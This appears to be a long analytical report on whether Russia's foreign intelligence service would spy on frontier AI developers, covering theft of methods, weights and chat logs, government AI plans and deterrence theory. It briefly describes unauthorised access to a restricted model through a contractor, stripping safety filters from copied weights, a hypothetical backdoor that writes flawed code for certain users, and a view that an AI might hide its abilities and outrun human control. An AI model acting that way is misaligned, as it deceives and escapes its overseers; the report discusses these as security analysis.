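Training methods can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study based partly on a workshop with 20 experts, reports that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A human spy could therefore be at least as well placed as a hacker to steal them, and the developer might never find out. Some secrets also get out without a spy. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes how Anthropic accidentally published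 about 500,000 lines of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

Better methods reduce the computing a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods needs about eight times as much computing for the same result. A country short of chips therefore has good reason to want newer methods, but it still needs chips, data and engineers to use them. A thief without these could sell or give the methods to someone who has those resources. For the SVR, this would mean stealing for another country's industry, which fits poorly with its practice of stealing mainly for the Russian state.

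Unreleased models are attractive for a shorter time. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which it had restricted because of its hacking ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Russian-speaking criminals have already tried to get access to an unreleased AI model. Anthropic calls the group GTG-50020 and says it had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, in one case demanding at least $1.5 million for the stolen data. The group then broke into a testing system at a company that supplies AI services and stole the company's access keys for several developers' models. In a later campaign, it attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen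 routes without success.

A SecurityWeek summary describes this as an attempt to "steal" the model, but Anthropic says only "access", which could mean being able to send it requests. Anthropic says that the stolen keys belonged to customers and that the group never got into Anthropic's systems. The company is the only source for this and has an interest in reporting that the attempts failed. It describes the group as financially motivated and mentions no link to a Russian service.

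Still, if criminals can attack 30 AI companies in four days, the SVR could do the same without making AI developers a high priority. GTG-50020 apparently planned its attacks on AI companies where Anthropic could see them. That makes the lack of AI developers among the known targets of GTG-20006, the group linked to Midnight Blizzard, slightly stronger evidence that it wasn't targeting them, though professional spies are likely to be more careful.

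Test results may be more valuable to the Kremlin than the model itself. Moscow could learn what the United States might soon be able to do from a few pages on an unreleased model's abilities in hacking or weapons research, and it would need no special hardware to use them. Such a document is much less valuable once the developer publishes the results, and Anthropic publishes a good deal, including a 186-page risk report in August.

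### Models that are good at hacking

The SVR relies on breaking into networks, so it would have a direct use for a model that can help it do so. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own tests found Mythos 5 to be a large step up in offensive hacking, and the company offered it by invitation only. Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but more filters to block dangerous requests.

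The public model, Fable 5, and the restricted one, Mythos 5, have the same weights and differ in their filters. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5, because they could run the weights without the filters. Anthropic can't protect the dangerous version by storing it separately, since the same weights have to be on the machines that serve the public.

The SVR wouldn't need the weights, though, if it could use someone else's access to a model. Anthropic shares Mythos-class models with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The first participants were mainly large technology companies. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, France, Germany, South Korea and Australia. Cyber Security News lists power, water, health care and communications among the new sectors. When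 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access.

Anthropic has already lost control of such access once. In April 2026, members of a private online forum began using Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and that they used the model regularly but not for hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same incident. In that account, a few contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which stopped them within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. An intelligence service with a source at the same contractor could presumably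 have gone unnoticed for as long.

How much the SVR would gain is less clear, because ordinary models already help hackers a great deal. Anthropic found that the hackers in its September account, including GTG-20006, had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that none had used Fable or Mythos for hacking. One Chinese-speaking group used these models to search network equipment for flaws its makers didn't know about, and a single workflow turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real.

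A restricted model's lead is also short. In early June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies might have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 (reported in Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). The leading developers will presumably have something better by then, so a service that wanted to keep up would have to keep stealing new models. Lasting access through a partner organisation would avoid the need for repeated theft, but Anthropic could then see what the SVR was doing with the model.

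The flaws that these models find may be a better target than the models. Companies look for flaws in important software so that the makers can repair them, and until the repairs reach everyone, attackers could use a list of those flaws to break in. The tools that the SVR stole from FireEye relied on well-known methods, whereas these flaws would be new to most defenders. Hackers could use the list immediately, without special hardware or a customer in industry. Software makers and the organisations doing the searching also have parts of the list, so the developer isn't the only place to find it.

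Software that breaks encryption could be worth even more. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break certain encryption standards used to protect financial systems, communications and sensitive national security information. New encryption protects only new messages, whereas repairing a software flaw closes it for good. If Russia has recorded other governments' encrypted traffic over the years, the right software could still decrypt it.

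Its value depends on whether the recorded messages use those standards, which Mehta doesn't name. If they do, the SVR could steal this technology to get political secrets, so its usual preference for politics over technology would not protect the developers.

### What people tell chatbots

Developers' chat logs might include an official's request to improve a negotiating brief, a journalist's notes from a confidential source, or a Russian exile's questions about how to apply for asylum without endangering relatives at home. The SVR would mainly want the official's chats, while the FSB, which pursues exiles abroad, would have more use for the journalist's and the exile's. The names of sources and relatives can stay useful for years, whereas the brief may be out of date in a month.

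The conversations a thief could steal depend partly on how long the developer keeps them. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them, or for 30 days, as before, if the user refuses. At the time, OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days. But in May 2025 a US court ordered it to preserve even deleted conversations as evidence in news publishers' copyright case, and the order stayed in force until September.

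Business and government customers can exclude much more. In 2025 neither company trained models on these customers' conversations by default, and both offered some of them "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store requests and replies after answering, except where, for example, the law requires it. Government agencies could also use the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, where any stored conversations might be kept instead. A careful ministry can therefore leave little for a spy to find at the AI developer, but an official who uses a personal account has none of these protections.

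Some conversations reach a developer without the user knowing. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, passed their customers' live conversations through Claude and used the replies as training data. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that some of these conversations included sensitive information. If the allegation is true, someone who chose a Chinese chatbot may still have left a record with an American company.

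If the SVR already knows whose conversations it wants, though, hacking that person is easier than breaking into the developer. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006 stole passwords saved in victims' browsers and took over WhatsApp accounts, hiding that it had read the messages. The same hackers could open a victim's chatbot history from the victim's own computer, which would look to the developer like a normal visit.

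Only the developer can offer a search across all its users, which could let a service find people it had never heard of, such as an unhappy official in a foreign ministry. The difficulty is that even an accurate search could return far more false matches than real ones. Suppose a developer stores conversations from 500 million people, including 5,000 officials the SVR would like to find, and a search picks out 99 percent of the officials but also wrongly picks out 1 percent of everyone else. The SVR would get 4,950 officials mixed in with about 5 million other people. Account records would help, because a work address or phone number narrows the search, but employers can exclude the conversations of officials who use work accounts.

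Copying that much data would also carry a high risk of discovery. A more realistic operation would use a corrupt employee, or a hacker with an employee's access, to look up a few dozen names. The SVR would probably do this if it already had such a source, but the conversations alone seem a weak reason to spend years acquiring one.

### Files on spies, officials and staff

The SVR could want a developer's files on state-backed misuse for counterintelligence, which also motivated its hackers at Microsoft. Some of the information in those files is public. Martin points out that Anthropic's September account included technical traces that other companies' security teams can look for, so the hackers can see which of their tools and servers it exposed.

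The developers' correspondence with governments is closest to the SVR's main task, but it goes out of date quickly. During a dispute between Anthropic and the US administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted to Fortune (2026) that the two would reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. An SVR report on the relationship could be wrong by the time it was read in Moscow. The SVR could also get this correspondence from the governments, whose communications it has long experience of reading.

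Personal data on staff stays useful much longer, since family ties and personal history rarely change. The SVR would mainly use it to choose whom to recruit and how. Much of it is available without breaking into anything. Igor D'iu's handlers allegedly gave him detailed profiles of Palantir employees, and nobody has said that these came from the company's files. But an employer may also know things that rarely appear online, such as debts, visa problems or a grievance against a manager.

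A recruiter can also learn such things by getting to know the employee. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for company secrets. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), he advises companies to teach their executives to recognise manipulation. The article's warning signs include persistent questions about sensitive business and a relationship that moves unusually fast.

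### What the developers say about the threat

In the filing it made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. Another risk it lists is that rival companies, or people working for a government, might put pressure on its existing employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

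The warning about pressure is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings so that investors can't sue them for leaving one out. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence, because it concerns something that has already happened. But it doesn't point to Russia. Russian illegals use false identities, but they are few. US prosecutors have brought many cases over North Koreans who took remote jobs at American technology companies under false names, mostly to earn money, and an ordinary AI company would expect to encounter far more of these workers than Russian illegals.

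The developers are also spending money on security. According to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report of 24 November, OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Ma cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. By mid-November Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from 9 in 2025. Both companies were growing fast anyway, so their concern has grown less than these figures suggest.

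RAND's 2024 study offers a way to compare these defences with possible attackers. It sorts hacking operations into five tiers and defines a security level meant to stop each one. The tiers are amateurs, professional opportunists, crime syndicates and insiders, standard operations by leading state services, and finally those services' top-priority operations. A fourth-tier operation has roughly 100 skilled people for a year and up to $10 million, while a fifth-tier operation has about 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion.

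The developers have since improved their defences, but less than the study's top levels would require. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter measures against theft of its model weights, described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's safety levels are separate from RAND's security levels. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its security was still insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques. In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below RAND's level three. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China, according to Mehta.

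The same service can run operations in either of the top two tiers, depending partly on how much it wants the target. If the December assessments are right, a standard operation by a leading service might be enough to take a developer's weights. The SVR could then succeed even though AI developers rank low on its list of targets.

RAND's levels for weights may also overstate how well the companies protect everything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its methods only at level two. Email and test reports have to circulate among many more people than weights do, so the political information that would interest the SVR most is probably also among the easiest to steal.

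## Collecting on developers to learn US government AI plans

Even if nobody in Russia could run a stolen model, the SVR might enter an AI developer to find out what Washington knows about AI and means to do with it. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The SVR has to warn Russia's leaders when the military balance is about to change.
2. The SVR's leaders think AI may change it.
3. Frontier developers hold part of what the US government knows and plans.
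4. Some of that is easier to get from the developers than from the government.

The duty to warn is the least doubtful of these claims, and the most doubtful is that developers are an easier source than the government. The argument depends heavily on that last claim, because a service that can read the Pentagon's communications has much less need to read OpenAI's.

### The duty to warn

When Putin addressed the SVR in 2022, he put other states' military plans "first of all", and the KGB's priorities for 1984 included signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, who supplied the 1984 list, later described how the KGB looked for those signs under Operation RYAN, which began in 1981. Moscow told KGB officers in London to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and to watch the price of donated blood, which had no price because British donors weren't paid. Officers who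 saw no sign of war still reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

So a service that fears a surprise will collect intelligence from places that play no part in deciding on war, such as blood banks, if events there might reveal a decision. An AI developer could be such a place, since sudden secrecy there, for example, might look like a sign of a breakthrough. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. But a company that was merely afraid of spies would do the same, and an officer under orders to find signs might not mention that explanation.

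The SVR shares this duty with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU would more naturally try to learn whether American AI can find Russian missile launchers, and the SVR what the president intends to do if it can.

### What Naryshkin has said about AI and nuclear deterrence

Russia deters attacks by being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI might weaken that deterrent, for instance by helping an attacker find the submarines and mobile launchers Russia would use to retaliate. SVR director Sergei Naryshkin has publicly raised this possibility at least twice.

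On 21 October 2025 he spoke to the heads of the security and intelligence services of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. TASS's *Struggle for AI dominance becomes new conflict zone*, based on a transcript the SVR published, reports that he repeated an estimate that AI's productivity may double about every six months. He also cited leading technology firms' forecasts that AI could make scientific discoveries on its own within three years. He said it couldn't be ruled out that such advances would affect the strategic balance and, "regrettably", the existing system of nuclear deterrence, but in TASS's account he didn't explain how.

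Naryshkin then said that these forecasts needed "rigorous verification, including by intelligence agencies". This is the closest any known public statement by the SVR comes to a collection requirement for frontier developers. The forecasts are public, so to verify them a spy would have to learn whether the companies' own staff believe them and what the unreleased models can do. But Naryshkin moved straight on to Western interference in other countries. He called it a critical priority to counter deepfakes, satellite signals and digital payments to protesters, to prevent "colour revolutions", the Kremlin's term for uprisings it blames on the West.

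In December 2025 Naryshkin wrote about AI again, in an article for the SVR's journal, *Razvedchik*. According to TASS's *AI-based robotics to trigger new round of arms race*, he wrote that robotics, synthetic biology and control systems based on AI were setting off a new arms race, and complained that advanced civilian research was now secret. He also wrote that scientific intelligence helps the state make science policy, choose where to concentrate people and money, and manage the risks of investing in research. A service that collects for this purpose would want to know which of a developer's expensive experiments had failed, and Russia could use that information without acquiring more chips.

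Naryshkin made his second statement on deterrence on 28 May 2026, at an international security forum near Moscow. In the translation in Veridica's *The Kremlin is concerned about its growing technological gap with Ukraine*, he said that "a number of IT corporations" predict that AI may influence the strategic balance and nuclear deterrence, and that some had even declared that "the era of nuclear deterrence is over". He replied that, thank God, the era of nuclear deterrence had not even begun, and advised Western "hawks" not to test this.

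Naryshkin didn't name the company he was quoting, but it was probably Palantir. Over the weekend of 18–19 April, Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, 22 points from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. In point 12, the company wrote that "the atomic age is ending" and that "a new era of deterrence built on A.I. is set to begin". Naryshkin could easily have seen the post. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports 32 million views within days, and DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports an international row over it. His wording differs slightly, since he said the atomic age "is over" rather than "is ending". It may have changed in translation, or he may have had another company in mind.

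If the quotation came from Palantir, it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Palantir isn't one, and it was arguing that Silicon Valley should build AI weapons, which Palantir would help supply. Finding the sentence also required no spying. Igor D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him after Palantir's staff that summer, but investigators say the motive was the company's help to Ukraine, so his case is weak evidence of a link to the speech.

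### How much of this is propaganda

The May speech is poor evidence of what the SVR believes. The Kremlin presented the forum as its alternative to the Munich Security Conference, according to CEPA, and the SVR backed the effort, so Naryshkin was addressing a foreign audience at an event his own service was promoting. AI was a small part of the speech. Reuters' *Russia’s foreign spy chief accuses NATO of preparing for ‘large-scale conflict’* (2026), a short dispatch, covers only his accusations against NATO and the European Union. Naryshkin also used the AI passage to lead into a nuclear threat, and he often makes such threats. RIA Novosti's *Россия ответственно относится к статусу ядерной державы, заявил Нарышкин* (2026) reports that he said on 30 November that Russia treats its nuclear status responsibly but would stop at nothing if a threat became fatal.

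Veridica reads the passage as a hint that Russia might use nuclear weapons if Ukraine keeps striking deep inside Russia, and as a sign that Moscow wants to regain access to Western technology. The nuclear hint is clear enough, but the quoted words don't express a wish for technology.

The SVR also has a record of alarming claims. In February 2026 it alleged that Britain and France were secretly planning to send Ukraine parts for a nuclear missile. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Warns of Potential Threat of Ukraine Acquiring Nuclear Weapons From West* (2026) says the agency "often issues sweeping claims about supposed Western plots". A claim that an AI threatens Russia's deterrent would fit this pattern.

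However, the October statement is harder to explain as propaganda. Nuclear weapons are Russia's strongest claim to be a great power, and Naryshkin gained nothing obvious by admitting to neighbouring governments that AI might devalue them. The usual Russian line is the opposite. In June 2024 Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said that Russia's work on deterrence would keep it safe for decades even in an age of AI, according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. Naryshkin publicly expressed similar confidence at the forum in May 2026. He had been more cautious in October, when he was speaking to fellow intelligence chiefs, so the October statement is probably closer to his real view.

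Other officials take the military uses of AI seriously without suggesting that a decisive change is near. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said in October 2026 that some countries were set on militarising AI and that Russia had to be ready (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Песков констатировал стремление ряда стран к использованию ИИ в качестве оружия* (2026)). In November Putin described AI as a potentially more powerful tool for both creation and harm, including in war (RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026)). Two days earlier, a defence ministry official named Shcherbinin had dismissed much of what Palantir and the arms company Anduril say about AI in combat as marketing (RIA Novosti's *В Минобороны оценили заявления американской Palantir о применении ИИ в боях* (2026)).

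More alarming ideas also circulate in Moscow. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who sits on the advisory board of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, told a seminar it held with the diplomatic university MGIMO that an AI might hide that it had surpassed human intelligence and then improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025) also records her view that states which build AI thoroughly into government and defence will gain significant strategic advantages. Nothing shows that the SVR agrees with her.

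Russia's leaders therefore seem to regard AI's effect on military power as a serious open question. That is reason enough to ask their spies to investigate it, but it doesn't show that they would reassign officers working on Ukraine to do so.

### What the developers know about Washington

American developers and the US government have become much more closely involved since 2024. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. In July 2026 the Russian technology site CNews reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared AI with nuclear weapons and said that US intelligence had begun working with American technology companies (CNews' *Глава ЦРУ сравнил искусственный интеллект с ядерным оружием* (2026)). After that,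 an SVR analyst would have found it hard to doubt that the companies mattered.

A developer can learn from a contract what an agency wants to do with AI, sometimes before the agency has told anyone else. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company wouldn't let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) describes the dispute as a threat to Palantir too. Anyone reading Anthropic's internal mail from those weeks would have learned which uses the Pentagon insisted on and how far each side was willing to go. But newspapers soon reported much of this, and relations changed again within months.

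Through government testing, AI developers and the US government share confidential information about unreleased models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major new models before and after release. The developer knows what its model can do and will often know what worried the government's testers.

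People also move between the services and the companies. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt, according to Constantin. Former officials have to keep the secrets they learned in office, so their files at the company shouldn't contain any, but their correspondence with old colleagues may still show what worries US officials. However, hiring such people usually makes a company harder to spy on.

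Developers also help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Congressional offices' comments on a draft like this are more useful to a spy than the draft itself, because they show what might pass and not just what the company wants.

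A developer therefore sees only part of the government's AI plans. It knows what it sells to the Pentagon, but not how the Pentagon's war plans depend on it, and it may not know what its rivals sell. The classified part of its work should stay on government networks, where someone reading the company's ordinary mail can't reach it. But OpenAI decides when to train its next model and how much computing to use, so the government knows only what the company tells it about those decisions.

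### Whether the government is the easier source

The SVR has many ways to learn about American AI policy without touching a developer.

| Source | What it is good for | Weakness compared with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Decisions, budgets, military uses, test results | The most sensitive papers are on classified networks |
| Congress | Draft laws, export controls, briefings by agencies | Learns of new models late and in outline |
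| Defence contractors | How the armed forces use AI in practice | Know little about models still in training |
| Think tanks | Former officials' opinions, ideas before they become policy | Hold few secrets |
| Allied governments | What Washington tells its partners, some test results | See only what Washington or the companies share |
| Press | Disputes, leaked drafts, hiring, contracts | Slower and less complete, though free |

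Government agencies and think tanks are usually better sources on government policy than a developer, and the SVR's hackers have already got into US federal agencies, European ministries and think tanks. Some allied governments also hold technical secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, so the SVR might learn about an unreleased American model from the British government.

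Contractors may know more than developers about how AI is used in war. Palantir's clients include the CIA, and its Maven software supplied data for numerous airstrikes in the war against Iran, according to DW. If Moscow wanted to know how well American forces choose targets with AI, Palantir would be a more direct source than the developer of the model inside the software.

Naryshkin can even ask the CIA's director, Ratcliffe, about US AI plans directly. Ratcliffe visited Moscow on 25 August 2026, and Naryshkin confirmed that the two had held talks, adding that he meets the head of some foreign service almost every week (European Pravda's *Russian foreign intelligence head confirms meeting with CIA director* (2026)). Because nobody would expect Ratcliffe to describe an unreleased model honestly, or the SVR to take his word for it, such talks give the SVR an official position to check, which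 is a common reason for wanting secret documents.

These alternatives reduce what a break-in at a developer would add. Suppose, for illustration, that the SVR has a 50 percent chance of obtaining a test report from a government agency and an independent 30 percent chance of obtaining it by breaking into the developer. Trying both gives it a 65 percent chance, or 1 − (0.5 × 0.7). The break-in adds 15 percentage points, half of the 30 it would add if the SVR had no other source. It would add the full 30 for a document that never leaves the company, such as a private estimate of what next spring's model will do.

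The developer is thus the easier source for a fairly small set of secrets: what unreleased models can do, when the next ones are due, and what the company's leaders privately expect. Ordinary company email may also be easier to reach than a classified network, and some officials may write to a company more frankly than they would speak in public. But a government department or committee office is at least as good a source for most of what a Russian president would want to know about American AI policy. The SVR also has experience getting into those, and files stolen from the State Department would cover Ukraine and sanctions too.

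### The claim that rivals would watch, and might sabotage

A much stronger version of this motive appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rival states would try to stop any one country from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

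The argument starts from the rival's position. If the leading country succeeds and keeps control of its AI, it may gain an overwhelming military advantage, perhaps including a way to neutralise nuclear weapons. If it succeeds but loses control, the rival may suffer along with everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, so it has reason to prevent them while it still can. The most dangerous moment would be when AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow.

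AI projects are also vulnerable because they depend on huge data centres, power supplies and staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a capable state could disrupt them by means ranging from covert sabotage to a missile. If every leading state knows this, none can expect to race to dominance undisturbed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as both a description of existing incentives and a policy to build on.

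The scheme can't work without espionage, because a state has to watch the companies developing a rival's AI to know how far the rival has got and when to threaten it. If the paper is right, AI developers would rank near the top of any threatened state's list of intelligence targets, for the same reason that missile bases did in the Cold War.

Among MAIM's critics, Jason Ross Arnold doubts in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals could detect a decisive project in advance. Rivals can count chips and buildings, but a better training method may leave no outward trace, so they might miss the project that matters or attack a harmless one. This weakens MAIM as a way of keeping the peace, but it strengthens the case for spying on developers, because a state that can't judge progress from satellite pictures needs information from inside the companies.

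Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object to the Cold War analogy. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that may never threaten it, and to trust that the other side won't escalate. Governments have good reasons to hesitate, especially if sabotage would only delay the project by a few months.

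David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that MAIM needs a clearer line than the start of AI self-improvement, which is difficult to identify and may come too late to act on. AI already does a good deal of AI research, and labs disagree about how much it speeds them up, so a spy trying to identify when self-improvement began would probably report several different points.

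### What this would mean for Russia

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory concerns states that could each cripple the other's AI projects, but Russia has little frontier AI for the United States to cripple. Tseshkovskaya said at the PIR Center seminar that Russia was still working on basic technical problems and expanding its computing capacity. The United States would therefore have to threaten something other than Russian AI to deter Russian sabotage, and Russia would have little AI progress of its own to lose by starting a round of mutual sabotage.

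Russia also has more to lose from superintelligence than most other countries without frontier AI, because most of its standing comes from its ability to destroy American cities. A middling power with no nuclear weapons is already weaker than the United States, and superintelligence would only widen the gap. If AI removed Russia's nuclear threat, Russia would lose most of its standing at once, and it couldn't recover by building the same AI.

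This gives Russia a strong reason to want early warning, but a weaker reason to sabotage anything. As long as its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike and get past defenses, Russia can deter even a country with much better AI. Naryshkin answered Palantir's apparent boast with a nuclear threat, not a promise to stop anybody's research. Sabotage would risk war with the United States over a danger that might not be real. If Russia did choose sabotage, the GRU would be more likely to carry it out than the SVR, whose role would be to collect intelligence.

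There is little sign that Russia's foreign intelligence service watches developers as MAIM would predict. A state that thought it might lose its deterrent in two or three years would target the leading laboratories repeatedly, and would probably be caught sometimes. Since no such campaign is publicly known, either Moscow doesn't believe that a decisive project is close or it is getting what it needs elsewhere. A sudden increase in Russian attempts on developers would be better evidence of Moscow's alarm than any public speech.

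Moscow would most urgently want to know whether American AI can find Russian submarines, track mobile missile launchers or interfere with the orders to fire, which is a narrower question than whether superintelligence is near. Spying on a developer could reveal how capable the underlying models are becoming. But the US Navy and its contractors would know whether anyone has turned those models into a working system for hunting submarines, and OpenAI might not.

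## Russia's AI ambitions and its capacity to use stolen technology

Russia trails the United States and China in AI. KCSI argues that this gap has made stealing technology "not merely convenient but essential" for Russia. The opposing argument is that a country too weak to build frontier AI will also struggle to use what it steals, much as Soviet industry never used most of the documents Soviet spies collected. Which argument is closer to the truth depends on what the spies steal, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one.

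### What Putin has asked for

Putin approved Russia's first national AI strategy by decree in October 2019. The decree, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), also required yearly progress reports and money in each federal budget until 2030. On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference in Moscow, he said that the strategy needed to be updated and extended to 2036 if Russia wanted a leading position in AI. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank.

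Putin wanted institutions to digitise large amounts of reliable data for training Russian AI models, according to *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (Luan, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency. He also wanted phones to offer their owners a choice of AI models that includes Russian ones, and the state to help Russian models spread faster so that investing in them pays. He wanted scientists to use AI more, especially in the national technology projects, and proposed that the state and private investors share the cost of new data centres.

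His reasons were largely defensive. According to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026), he warned that somebody abroad could press a button "and everything stops working", or secretly use the software for their own ends. He reminded the audience that foreign "partners" had left and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. He also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. But he didn't want to shut out foreign AI. Prime's *Путин на AI Journey* (2026) quotes him as opposing excessive bans because blocking technology is "simply impossible".

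In April Putin had told a government meeting that Russia needed its own foundation models, which are large general models that others can build on. According to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*, he said they should be globally competitive and have "a maximal level of sovereignty", meaning that Russian companies should carry out every stage of development so that Russian engineers control every part of the result.

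Stolen weights would meet only some of these demands. The American developer couldn't switch off a copy running in Russia, but the copy would still have American values, and Russia couldn't be sure that it had no hidden behaviour, such as writing flawed code when it recognised a Russian military project. Russian officers have reason to worry about this because the CIA tampered with products that Line X stole. A stolen model also wouldn't show that Russian engineers could make the next one. Putin's policy therefore gives Russian spies more reason to steal training methods than a finished model, though the armed forces might accept a stolen model for secret work.

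In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission to coordinate AI policy. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, FSB director Alexander Bortnikov and Sberbank chief executive German Gref among the commission's members, but not SVR director Sergei Naryshkin. The list may be incomplete, and Naryshkin can speak to Putin without a commission. But Belousov and Bortnikov have their own intelligence services, the GRU and the FSB. If the commission's work led to a request for stolen AI, it could easily go to one of them instead of the SVR.

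### How good Russian models are

Sberbank (Sber) released GigaChat 4 at the same conference. Anyone may download the model, change it and sell products based on it. Sber's press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), describes a model that can work in the background for several hours and take more than a hundred steps, planning the work, using other software and correcting its mistakes. Sber also released a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026).

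Sber compared GigaChat 4 with four Chinese models and one French one, Mistral Large 4. By Sber's own scoring, GigaChat 4 came first in Russian conversation, with 86 points to 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied with a DeepSeek model for first on general tasks, at 87. It scored 85 in programming, but Sber doesn't give its rank there, presumably because at least one rival did better. Sber left out every American model and everything from the Chinese company Moonshot, so "among the leaders" describes GigaChat 4's standing only within the group Sber chose.

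Gref was franker in September 2026. He said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and that China was about as far behind the United States, according to Computerra's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). That would put Russia roughly a year behind American developers. He blamed a shortage of computing power and said Russian work was otherwise as good as Chinese work.

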